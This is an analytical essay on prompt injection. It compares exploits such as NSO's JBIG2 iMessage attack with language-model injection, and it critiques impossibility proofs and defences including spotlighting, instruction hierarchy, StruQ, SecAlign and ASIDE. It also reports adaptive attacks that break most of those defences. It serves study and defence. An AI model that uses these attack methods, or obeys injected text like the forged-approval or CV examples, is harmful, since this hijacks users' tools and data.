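The attackers built a small processor out of the format's logical operations, which work like the gates in an electronic circuit when they act on single pixels. It consisted of more than 70,000 drawing commands and could add, compare and search memory. The attackers used it to navigate the phone's memory, which the bug had allowed the file to access. Without the bug, the same operations could only have changed pixels.

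The improvised processor only started the next stage of the attack, which escaped from the restricted process in which the image decoder ran. That stage consisted of expressions in a query language that Apple had extended in 2007 to let expressions call almost any function. Beer and Groß (2022) found no memory corruption in this stage and wrote that it was unclear where the features it used ended and the vulnerabilities began. Apple later removed much of the language's power.

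### Is Turing-completeness a measure of danger?

Three years before anyone described the JBIG2 attack, Dullien complained that security researchers paid too much attention to Turing-completeness. In the 2018 blog post *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, he points out that no everyday computer is strictly Turing-complete without outside help, because none has unlimited memory. He adds that very simple systems can meet the definition if they have enough memory, even one with a single instruction that subtracts and then jumps depending on the result.

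According to Dullien, an attacker wants to do arithmetic and to read and write any part of memory, and whether this is possible depends on which states the attacker can put the target into. Dullien also objects to calling every unexpected means of computation a weird machine. A style sheet that runs Rule 110 uses CSS as it was designed, so the browser never enters a weird state.

Some of his colleagues use the terms differently. *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, defines weird machines as partly Turing-complete pieces of code. Yet its example is a short function that adds an item to a list. An attacker could misuse this function to read or change memory at an address of his choice. The function is dangerous because of its access to memory, although it computes almost nothing.

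The JBIG2 attack also fits Dullien's view. The bug let the attackers read and write memory, and the logical operations let them do arithmetic. Beer and Groß describe the result as equivalent to JavaScript in computing power, but they also say the decoder went through a fixed list of commands once. Such a computation always ends, so it is not strictly Turing-complete, but it was powerful enough to help take over a phone.

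A later attack is a better test because it came from the same company and again used an image sent through iMessage. In September 2023 Apple fixed a bug in its handling of WebP, a newer format, after Citizen Lab found the attack on the phone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation in Washington. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Beer (2025) expected to find another computer built from image operations, because some of WebP's seemed suitable, but found none. The part of the image that triggered the bug was only about a kilobyte long, and decoding stopped almost immediately afterwards.

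When the attackers sent the message in 2023, they already knew the addresses they needed, so they didn't have to calculate any. Beer suspects that they got them through a separate flaw involving HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system. The attack still had to chain together functions that were already on the phone, which is a familiar kind of programming, but it didn't need a new weird machine. In 2021, the attackers had needed to calculate addresses on the phone because they didn't know them beforehand.

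This supports Dullien on the main point. An attacker needs enough computing power to use the access he has, and the amount depends on what he already knows. Heartbleed required none, since the server sent back its own memory. Computing power can help when an attacker lacks information. The catalogue argues that a hidden program lets him work out what to do on the target instead of attacking blindly, and the 2021 case is a good example.

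Turing-completeness matters more to someone trying to prove a system safe, because Rice's theorem then applies. But a system such as a PowerPoint presentation that simulates a computer can be very hard to analyse and still have no access to anything valuable.

### Reprogramming a neural network

Researchers have found similar effects in neural networks without a memory bug. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed, Ian Goodfellow and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein took six networks trained to recognise objects in photographs and made them do other tasks without changing the networks. One task was counting white squares. The researchers placed a small picture of the squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with coloured pixels. They chose "tench" to mean one square and "goldfish" two, then adjusted the border until the network's answers were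 correct.

The same border worked for every picture in a task. Other borders made the networks read handwritten digits and sort small photographs into categories. Networks with random weights, the internal numbers that training normally sets, were much harder to reprogram. This suggests that the borders used abilities the networks had already learned, much as an ordinary exploit reuses existing code. But the researchers had to design the borders using each network's weights, and then translate the network's answers themselves. A stranger who could send a picture to somebody else's system could usually do neither.

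In the purely theoretical paper *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024), Ruizhong Qiu, Zhe Xu, Wenxuan Bao and Hanghang Tong later proved that prompting can be Turing-complete. There is a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt describes the program, and the transformer carries it out one step at a time, writing intermediate results as tokens that it can read again later. Its weights stay the same throughout, so it behaves much like Turing's universal machine, with the prompt and its own output as the tape.

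The proof is about a transformer whose weights the researchers specified for this purpose. It assumes the model can write as many intermediate tokens as the computation requires, and can calculate with greater precision as the text gets longer. It shows what this kind of network can do in principle, but not that a trained chatbot will follow a long program reliably, or that a stranger's text can make it abandon its developer's instructions.

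### What prompt injection requires

Prompt injection needs much less than any of this. Riley Goodside's instruction to GPT-3 and the hidden line in the engineer's CV were both ordinary English that corrupted no memory and contained no program in the usual sense. The attacker only has to write text that changes what the model does next, and many models respond to instructions in text because their developers trained them to.

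Dullien's model is also difficult to apply here because it begins with an intended machine. He could write out every rule of his password store in a few lines. Nobody has a comparable definition of how an assistant should summarise an email, so there is no agreed way to sort a language model's states into sane and weird ones. An injected CV may get a score of 95, but an excellent CV might get the same score on merit, so the employer can't tell from the score alone that anything has gone wrong.

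The second stage of the JBIG2 attack is a closer parallel to prompt injection than the image decoder is. It used a query language that could call functions, and the functions did what Apple had written them to do. EchoLeak similarly relied on Copilot's normal access to a user's documents. In both cases, untrusted data gained control of a feature that was already powerful.

Dullien's emphasis on what an attacker can reach is still useful for language models. The same model, with the same computing power, might run both a CV screener that can only return a number and an office assistant that can open private files. An attacker who hijacks the screener can get a weak candidate an interview, while one who hijacks the assistant may be able to read the company's correspondence.

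The model's abilities affect how much the attacker has to know. NSO's engineers built a processor out of drawing commands because their file had to locate what it needed on an unfamiliar phone. Someone who hijacks an office assistant may not need to know a confidential file's name or location, because the assistant already has a search function and can understand a description of the file.

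## The case that a language model cannot guarantee the boundary

A model that screens CVs has to read them, and everything it reads can affect the score. Some researchers conclude that no training can guarantee that a model treats an applicant's text purely as data. Britain's NCSC made this case in plain language in December 2025, and a mathematical version followed six months later. The mathematical version proves less than claimed, but part of the argument holds.

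### An inherently confusable deputy

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that engineers could fix older injection flaws because the underlying machines already handled instructions and data differently. A parameterised query, for example, enforces a difference between commands and values that the database engine already had. Some ARM processors similarly tag regions of memory and check the tags. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce. In his view, developers who train a model to favour instructions, or who mark part of the prompt as data, are trying to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

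He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, but one without a remedy like Hardy's. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks developers can reduce the risk but never remove it. He says they should assume that an attacker who gets text into the prompt can use any tool the model can call. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not suit a language model.

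He is attracted to a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could do nothing the stranger couldn't do. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

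David C sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. His caution is justified, because models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, such as the difference between French and English. A model could learn to tell instructions from data in the same way, but nothing would guarantee that it always did so correctly.

Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, told a London security conference that models have no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries within one sequence of tokens (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that an attacker can forge any boundary a model infers from content, because the attacker writes some of that content. They only sketch a proof, and they conclude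 only that a model cannot guarantee the boundary.

### What the theorem requires of a model

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that perfect prevention is impossible. They first define a security property called Semantic-Faithful Control. Under this property, a model's decisions to refuse a request, call a tool, write to its memory or route a request to a particular policy may depend on what untrusted text means but not on how it is encoded.

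Let *s* be the developer's instructions, and let *u* and *u′* be two untrusted texts with the same meaning for the task. The model must give each of these decisions exactly the same probability whether it receives *s* followed by *u* or *s* followed by *u′*. For example, a bank's assistant that refuses to reveal another customer's balance should be just as likely to refuse if the request uses an unusual character encoding or ends with a meaningless string.

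Existing models don't have this property. Pant and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Andy Zou and others found near-meaningless strings that made several models comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. The theorem is meant to show that models of this type can't avoid this failure, however well developers train them.

### The argument step by step

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a single table. The word "send" therefore gets the same embedding in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email, so the embedding contains no information about who wrote the word.

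The second step asks how well anyone could recover the source from the model's internal numbers. Suppose an observer sees one internal representation, which is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and has to guess which. The lowest possible error rate is:

P = ½(1 − TV)

TV stands for total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. It equals half the sum of the differences between their probabilities for each outcome, ignoring minus signs.

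Imagine a model with only three possible representations:

| Representation | Trusted text | Untrusted text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| B | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| C | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

The differences add up to 120 points, so TV is 0.6 and P is ½(1 − 0.6), or 0.2. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for B and C. It mislabels 30% of trusted text and 10% of untrusted text, an average of 20%. The error can reach zero only if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same representation.

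An attacker can also do better than average by writing text that produces A, which the observer always labels as trusted. Pant and colleagues give a second formula for this case. They expect the error to approach 50%, the rate for random guessing, as attackers put in more effort, but they say they haven't proved it.

The third step follows the untrusted text through the model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers at every position by taking a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones. At the position where the model is about to choose its next token, the sum has two parts:

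new value = Σ (weight × information) over trusted tokens + Σ (weight × information) over untrusted tokens

A model can score a CV only if the CV affects the computation that determines what the model does next.

Finally, developers can train a model on only a tiny share of the inputs it could receive. People can express the same request in endless ways, by rewording it, translating it, changing the characters or adding meaningless text. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so even ten tokens can form roughly 10^51 different sequences. Correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

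Pant and colleagues conclude from these steps that no defence inside the shared computation can guarantee their property for every input. They then restate the result more strongly, claiming that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible within such models.

### The architectures they exempt

The theorem doesn't apply if the model processes trusted and untrusted text in separate networks with a tightly limited connection, if its attention mechanism keeps untrusted text from reaching the computations that control actions, or if an external policy engine decides which actions to allow. Each of these designs also limits what an agent can do. For example, if an agent's tool calls can't depend on an email's contents, the agent can't look up a flight number it finds in the email. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the broader point that limits on what may influence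 a model can also limit what it helps people discover.

Pant and colleagues also exempt models that attach an unforgeable source label to every token and preserve it through all the layers. They name ASIDE, a design that gives instructions and data different embeddings, as an early example. This exemption is hard to reconcile with their third step, because they say that even perfect knowledge of each token's source wouldn't keep untrusted text out of the computation. Training would still determine how the model uses the labels.

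### What the measurements show

Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give to chatbots, with 50,000 user messages. Of the tokens in the prompts, 82% also appeared in the messages with the tokeniser of Mistral 7B, 66% with that of Llama 3.1 and 62% with that of Qwen 2.5. This confirms that instructions and data share most of their vocabulary, but texts that share most of their words can still be easy to tell apart, as contracts and love letters are.

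Overlap between whole passages, after the model has processed them in context, matters much more, and the proof assumes it. Pant and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a model with complete separation couldn't process user text in the same space as instructions. That doesn't follow. If instructions are printed in red and data in black, a reader can always tell which is which and still compare them.

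Pant and colleagues' evidence for the assumption comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fed it 300 samples of each kind of text and measured how far apart its internal representations of the two kinds were, using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are the same. It was 0.61 at the first layer, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They take this to mean that the model partly separates the two kinds of text, then loses some of that separation before it produces an output.

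These figures can't go into the formula, because maximum mean discrepancy is a different quantity from total variation distance. Two distributions with no overlap can have only a moderate maximum mean discrepancy. System prompts also differ from user messages in subject and style, so the test can't show how much of the separation is due to the source.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) designed a better test in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages in the tags that chat systems use to mark text from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

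They then gave the model a conversation about gardening with all the text tagged as the user's. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probes still gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning and 2% that it was the user's. The probes' readings also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

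This is good evidence that writing style can override the official label. It doesn't prove the assumption, because the probes could identify the tags around neutral text, which means some information about the source reaches the model's internal state. That information may survive in features the probes don't measure.

Pant and colleagues also tested how two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, behave under attack. They gave each model the role of a financial assistant with strict rules on what to refuse, then tried five known attack techniques. Both models refused all five. The attacks did change the length and framing of the answers and sometimes added a cautionary opening, which Pant and colleagues take as evidence that untrusted text reaches the relevant computation. They concede that none of these changes violates their property, since the models still refused. A more cautious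 answer to a suspicious message might even be an improvement.

The paper also says that the two models have identical internal geometry and differ only in training. Its figures don't support this. It measures separation by layer only in Llama, and the vocabulary overlap differed between the two models.

### Where the proof falls short

The final step of the proof treats "cannot guarantee" as "fails". Pant and colleagues show that training examples leave the model's response to some new wording undetermined, and they conclude that the model violates the property on that wording, although an undetermined response may still be the right one.

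If a model read a stranger's email to summarise it, but decided whether to refuse or call a tool solely from the developer's first line, it would satisfy the property for every possible email. This would be true even though both texts passed through the same embedding table and attention mechanism, and the model had seen only finitely many examples. The theorem's premises don't rule out training such a model, although test results alone couldn't prove that training had produced one.

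This imaginary model would be less useful than today's agents. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) makes usefulness a condition of its own impossibility theorem. It proves that no "wrapper", which rewrites prompts before a model reads them, can leave every safe prompt unchanged, make every unsafe prompt safe, and always rewrite similar prompts in similar ways. In outline, the proof uses a series of prompts that shades gradually from safe to unsafe. The wrapper leaves all the safe ones unchanged, so to avoid a sudden jump it must also leave the prompt exactly at the limit unchanged.

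Bhatt and colleagues assume a continuous range of prompts, and they checked the proof by computer. They point out that a wrapper could achieve complete safety by replacing every prompt with the same harmless one, though this would make the model useless. They also say the theorem doesn't rule out better training, a new architecture or a discontinuous wrapper, such as a blocklist.

A supplementary result by Pant and colleagues comes closer to showing that models must fail. Under extra assumptions, they argue that almost any meaningless change to the input that reaches the relevant part of the model will alter the probabilities of its decisions. But their property requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, so a change in the chance of refusal from 99.90% to 99.91% would violate it. The result also covers only "almost all" points in a continuous space. Real texts correspond to separate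 points in that space, so the result could hold without applying to any of them.

The argument about finite training would also apply to ordinary software, since no set of test inputs can certify a database engine. Programmers get stronger assurance by reasoning about the code, as Dullien did for his password store. A similar proof for a language model would have to start from billions of weights instead of a page of code. That may be hopeless in practice, but Pant and colleagues don't show that it is impossible.

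A more basic problem is that their property doesn't ensure resistance to prompt injection, because it allows a model's decisions to depend on the meaning of untrusted text. Suppose an email asks the assistant, in plain English, to forward the latest invoice to a stranger. A model that obeyed this request however it was worded would satisfy the property and still be open to attack.

Pant and colleagues could reply that the theorem works for any definition of "the same meaning". A developer could treat a CV with an injected line as meaning the same, for the task, as the CV without it, and the property would then forbid ordinary injections too. But somebody would first have to say which parts of every document matter to the task, and that is much of what the model is supposed to work out.

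These objections don't refute the narrower claim that passing tests cannot guarantee a model will ignore the next injection. This claim holds as long as untrusted text is part of the computation that chooses the model's actions and only training governs the text's influence. The model might ignore every injection anyone ever sends, but its developers couldn't know that from the tests. David C had already reached much the same conclusion without the formula, as had Bhattarai and Vu.

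### When a true message and a false one look the same

Some attacks succeed without any unusual wording because the agent can't check whether a claim is true. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the agent can't check the approval, an honest email and a forged one can give it the same information.

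Suppose the agent pays such claims with probability *p*. It will pay the forged claim with probability *p* and wrongly reject the honest one with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. For example, an agent that pays 20% of such claims will pay 20% of the forged ones and reject 80% of the honest ones.

This proof is short and sound, but as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make clear, it applies only if the two situations look identical. A trusted record of the department head's approvals would remove the problem for this claim, though they expect agents working alone to often meet claims they can't verify. The result would apply equally to a human clerk, or to a model that separated instructions from data perfectly, so it isn't specific to language models. It does show that a perfect boundary wouldn't prevent every attack.

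### A published response

Pant and colleagues' theorem has attracted little published discussion. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, accepts it and designs a system around it. His system calls a model repeatedly to strip instructions from untrusted text, which raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%, or to 87% against attackers who adapted to the defence. In one failure, the injected text asked for a haiku, and the model wrote one instead of summarising the relationship between two characters. Separate code controls which actions are allowed, so the injection could change the answer but not trigger an action.

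Shkolnikov takes the theorem to mean that failures of defences inside the model "cannot be driven to zero". The proof doesn't rule out a model that never fails, but it does support his decision not to rely on one.

### The comparison with buffer overflows

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an attack in which an overlong input can run as code. Computers keep programs and data in one memory, much as language models process instructions and data in one embedding space. In their account, containing buffer overflows took about three decades and many partial defences, including StackGuard (1998), which detects some kinds of overwriting; AMD's no-execute memory (2003); and languages such as Rust that prevent most memory errors. They expect prompt injection to need a similar combination of defences.

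They call the similarity an "isomorphism", a mathematical term for an exact match of structure, but say it is not part of the proof. The match is loose. They pair attention with the program counter, which holds the address of a processor's next instruction, but attention blends information from many positions at once instead of selecting one.

A buffer overflow happens because a program fails to check the length of its input. Prompt injection doesn't require a bug like this, because the model is supposed to read inputs such as emails and let them affect its answer.

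For the same reason, language models have no obvious equivalent of no-execute memory. A processor can display a photograph without running its bytes as instructions, so the operating system can forbid their execution without losing anything. A model handling an email has to let the contents influence its response, and sometimes its choice of action, because it could not use the email if all influence were forbidden.

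David C draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He contrasts prompt injection with buffer overflows and SQL injection, which he says engineers can fix by enforcing a real difference between instructions and data. His contrast is more accurate about the mechanism, but it makes fixing buffer overflows sound simpler than it was, since attackers found ways around no-execute memory. Pant and colleagues' comparison is more useful as practical advice, because they use it to tell developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to limit the damage.

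The telephone network is another precedent. Callers could once control it by whistling, because its control signals travelled on the same line as their voices. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how a new standard in the 1980s ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Engineers could separate control signals from voices completely because a telephone switch doesn't need to process the meaning of what callers say to connect a call.

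## The case for training or building the boundary into the model

The theorem of Pant and colleagues covers only models that process instructions and data together without an enforced separation, and it does not rule out that such a model might happen never to fail. Many machine-learning researchers would accept a model that rarely fails. They hope that training on the right examples, or making a small change to the network, can enable a model to distinguish a developer's instructions from a stranger's email. The methods range from extra punctuation in the prompt to a new step at the start of the network.

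### A score for separation

To compare these methods, researchers need to measure how well a model separates instructions from data. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed placing the same small request, called a probe, first among the instructions and then inside the data. A model that separates the two should carry out the request only when it appears among the instructions.

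Let *g* be a model that takes an instruction and some data as two inputs. Let *s* be the task, *d* the data and *x* the probe. The separation score is the average, over many examples, of:

D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how much two probability distributions over outputs differ. A model that joined its two inputs into one string would respond the same way whichever input contained the probe, so it would score zero.

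Nobody can add up every possible output of a language model, so the practical version looks for a single telltale word. In one example, the task is to judge whether a paragraph about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in a judgement about a product launch. If it does appear, the model has answered the question. The score then becomes:

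separation = (probes answered in the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (probes answered in the instructions)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instructions, and also answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. Its utility, the share of probes it answers when they are in the instructions, is 80%.

Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 such examples on nine models. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 73.2% for Google's small Gemma 2B, with GPT-4 at 20.8%. These figures probably understate the models' ability, because the test put the data in the part of the prompt reserved for the user, and developers train chat models to answer users. Telling GPT-4 explicitly which block to obey raised its score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had helped to write the test.

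Fine-tuning (further training on a specific kind of example) raised the average separation score for the seven other models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, because the models often failed to answer the probe even when it was a genuine instruction. A model can therefore get a high separation score partly by becoming worse at following instructions.

The probes are simple questions that aren't designed to deceive the model, so the score measures how often it confuses data with instructions by accident. A defence against attackers must also prevent the confusion they cause deliberately.

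### Marking the data

The shallowest method marks the untrusted text and leaves the model unchanged. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this, all developed at Microsoft. Delimiting puts chosen symbols before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking replaces every space in it with an unusual character, so that a document begins `The^quarterly^report`. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that capable models can read. In each case, the developer explains the marking in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything marked.

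The team tested these methods on 1,000 documents containing injections. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the model do what the attacker wanted, was between 50% and 60% without spotlighting. Delimiters cut it by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% for summarising documents and 8.0% for answering questions about them, and encoding cut it to 0% and 1.8% respectively. Datamarking didn't measurably worsen the model's performance on ordinary tasks, but encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

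All 1,000 injections were variations on one simple attack, which told the model to reply with a particular keyword. Hines and colleagues also warn that an attacker who learns the delimiters can include them in the injected text, which is the same problem as O'Brien's apostrophe. Encoding prevents that forgery, because the software encodes everything the attacker wrote. But the model still has to decode the text, and nothing forces it to ignore an instruction it finds there.

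Google's experience suggests that marking untrusted text may help more by garbling attacks than by telling the model where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a marker every eight characters. Further experiments suggested that it worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, which made the model less likely to recognise the words as an instruction.

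A later paper, *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026), tested injections that imitate the professional language of the surrounding document, such as a false analyst's comment in a financial report. Delimiters reduced successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 13 in 90 to 6 in 90, but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B. These numbers are small, and Pai tested only the weakest form of spotlighting. A false analyst's comment is also closer to a lie than to an instruction, so a model could treat it as data and still reach the wrong conclusion.

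### Ranking the sources

OpenAI tried to train the distinction into the model. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues compared existing language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and text from tools, such as web pages, last.

A model that ignored every instruction below the top level would be useless, so "The Instruction Hierarchy" distinguishes between lower-level instructions that fit the higher ones and those that conflict with them. If a developer sets up a car-sales assistant, it should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when a user tells it to sell a car for a dollar.

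The training examples followed the same division. For instructions that fit, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels. They then trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. They treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting.

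The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was up to 63% more robust than a similar model without this training, and up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack left out of the training. It also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI soon used the hierarchy in the commercial model GPT-4o mini, and other developers now train for something similar. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations of the higher levels more heavily. According to its literature review, no earlier published training method used more than three or four levels.

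The ranking also creates a new way to fail. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that assembles prompts, points out that a model trained to trust a label will give more influence to any text carrying it. If that software mistakenly puts a stranger's text under the user's label, the training helps the attacker.

### Fine-tuning on two channels

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines Simon Willison's idea of separate inputs for instructions and data with training that teaches the model to treat them differently. The paper presents this combination as the equivalent of a prepared statement.

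StruQ has two parts. The first is ordinary code that puts the instructions and the data into a fixed format, with reserved separators between them, and deletes any of those separators from the data. An attacker therefore can't forge the separators, though he can still write something that resembles them. The second is a model fine-tuned on both normal examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data. In all of them, the correct answer responds only to the instruction in the instruction section.

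Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against StruQ. An automated attack that used a second language model to rewrite the injection succeeded 9% of the time against a Llama model, down from 97% without StruQ. Another automated attack, which used the target model's weights to search for an effective string of characters, succeeded 58% of the time. The paper describes StruQ as "not yet fully secure".

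A follow-up called SecAlign blames part of this weakness on the training objective. StruQ's training rewards the right answer but never shows the model which wrong answer to avoid. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore gave the model two answers to each injected prompt. The good answer responds to the developer's instruction and the bad one responds to the injection. Training then minimises this quantity:

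loss = −log σ( β log [π(good) ÷ π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad) ÷ π₀(bad)] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave the same answer. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the new model stays to the original. The loss falls as training makes the good answer more likely and the bad answer less likely. In the tests, hand-written attacks never succeeded against the resulting models, and automated attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

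Some of that success came from a shortcut. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to larger models in *Meta-SecAlign*, the models became much worse at working as agents. In training, the injected instruction had always come at the end of the data, so the models had learned to ignore the last instruction they read. In a normal agent task, the last instruction is often the user's request. One defended model was asked to read a file and adjust a rent payment, and produced no output.

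The team fixed this by putting about half of the training injections at the start of the data. It also replaced example answers from an older model with answers from the model being trained. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents, moving the injections raised the share of tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on the final 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.7% on the undefended model.

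The first version of SecAlign passed its original tests while relying on an instruction's position rather than who wrote it. A low attack success rate doesn't show which rule a model has learned, and an attacker needs only one case where the learned rule differs from the intended one.

### Rotating the data

All these methods leave the model to work out each token's source from the tokens around it. Wallace and colleagues had suggested giving messages at different levels their own embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) implements a simple version of this for two levels.

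For instructions, ASIDE uses the model's ordinary embeddings. For data, it divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair through 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The rotation turns a pair such as (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The new embedding has the same length as the old one but is at right angles to it. All data tokens rotate in the same way, so the distances between them don't change, and "invoice" stays as close to "bill" as before. The model can therefore reuse what it has learned about words, and the rotation adds no weights. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing an attacker writes can give his text instruction embeddings.

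The rotation should help because it marks the data, so the model doesn't have to infer which text is data. The model still needs some fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means, and the researchers used about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers for this. They included no attacks, so that any improvement would come from the architecture.

The ASIDE experiments covered six models with 7 to 13 billion weights: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Mistral. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models fine-tuned in the usual way, with delimiters and a prompt explaining them. Utility stayed about the same, except that Mistral's dropped on one of two measures. This was a better result than in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, where models lost much of their usefulness as separation rose.

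The table shows average attack success rates on four sets of indirect injections. BIPIA is a public collection of injections in text and code. The last two rows use StruQ's tests, the first with familiar kinds of attack and the second with less familiar ones.

| Test | Usual fine-tuning | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
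| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

The results behind the averages vary widely. On the unfamiliar StruQ attacks, the rate for Qwen 3 fell from 45.3% to 7.6%, while the rate for the smaller Llama 2 rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation was responsible. When they gave the injected text instruction embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed the injection almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself has an effect.

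The study of the model's internal state is less encouraging. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could identify every token as instruction or data from the first layer, yet the model still often followed injected instructions. The StruQ attacks succeeded 41% and 47% of the time, only slightly less than without ASIDE.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks written before the attacker had seen the defence, but a real attacker can study the defence and adjust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 12 included spotlighting, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, as well as some filters and some defences meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers.

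The researchers used four kinds of attacker. One used the model's weights to calculate changes to the text. Another was a language model that learned by trial and error, and a third was a program that kept the most promising attempts and varied them. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a public competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best.

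Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. Against most of them, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| StruQ | below 2% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The 2% figure for StruQ comes from its developers' own tests. On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

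These rates don't predict what would happen to an ordinary email, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and could learn from repeated attempts. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. However, an attacker can do that work in advance. Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, so anyone can practise on a private copy. *PISmith* (2026) describes an automated attacker that, once trained, succeeded against the 8-billion-weight version of Meta-SecAlign 87% of the time at the first attempt, and every time within ten attempts.

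The study is strong evidence against trusting a defence because it resists a fixed list of attacks. It is weaker evidence about architecture, since none of the 12 defences changed the model's design. ASIDE's published results also come from fixed lists, and its attack success rates on some of them are already high.

### Why more attacks can make worse training

Nasr and colleagues suggest generating new attacks throughout training, because training has produced real robustness in image recognition only when developers did this. Developers of language models now do something similar. They run an automated attacker against their model, collect the injections that work, and train the model to resist them.

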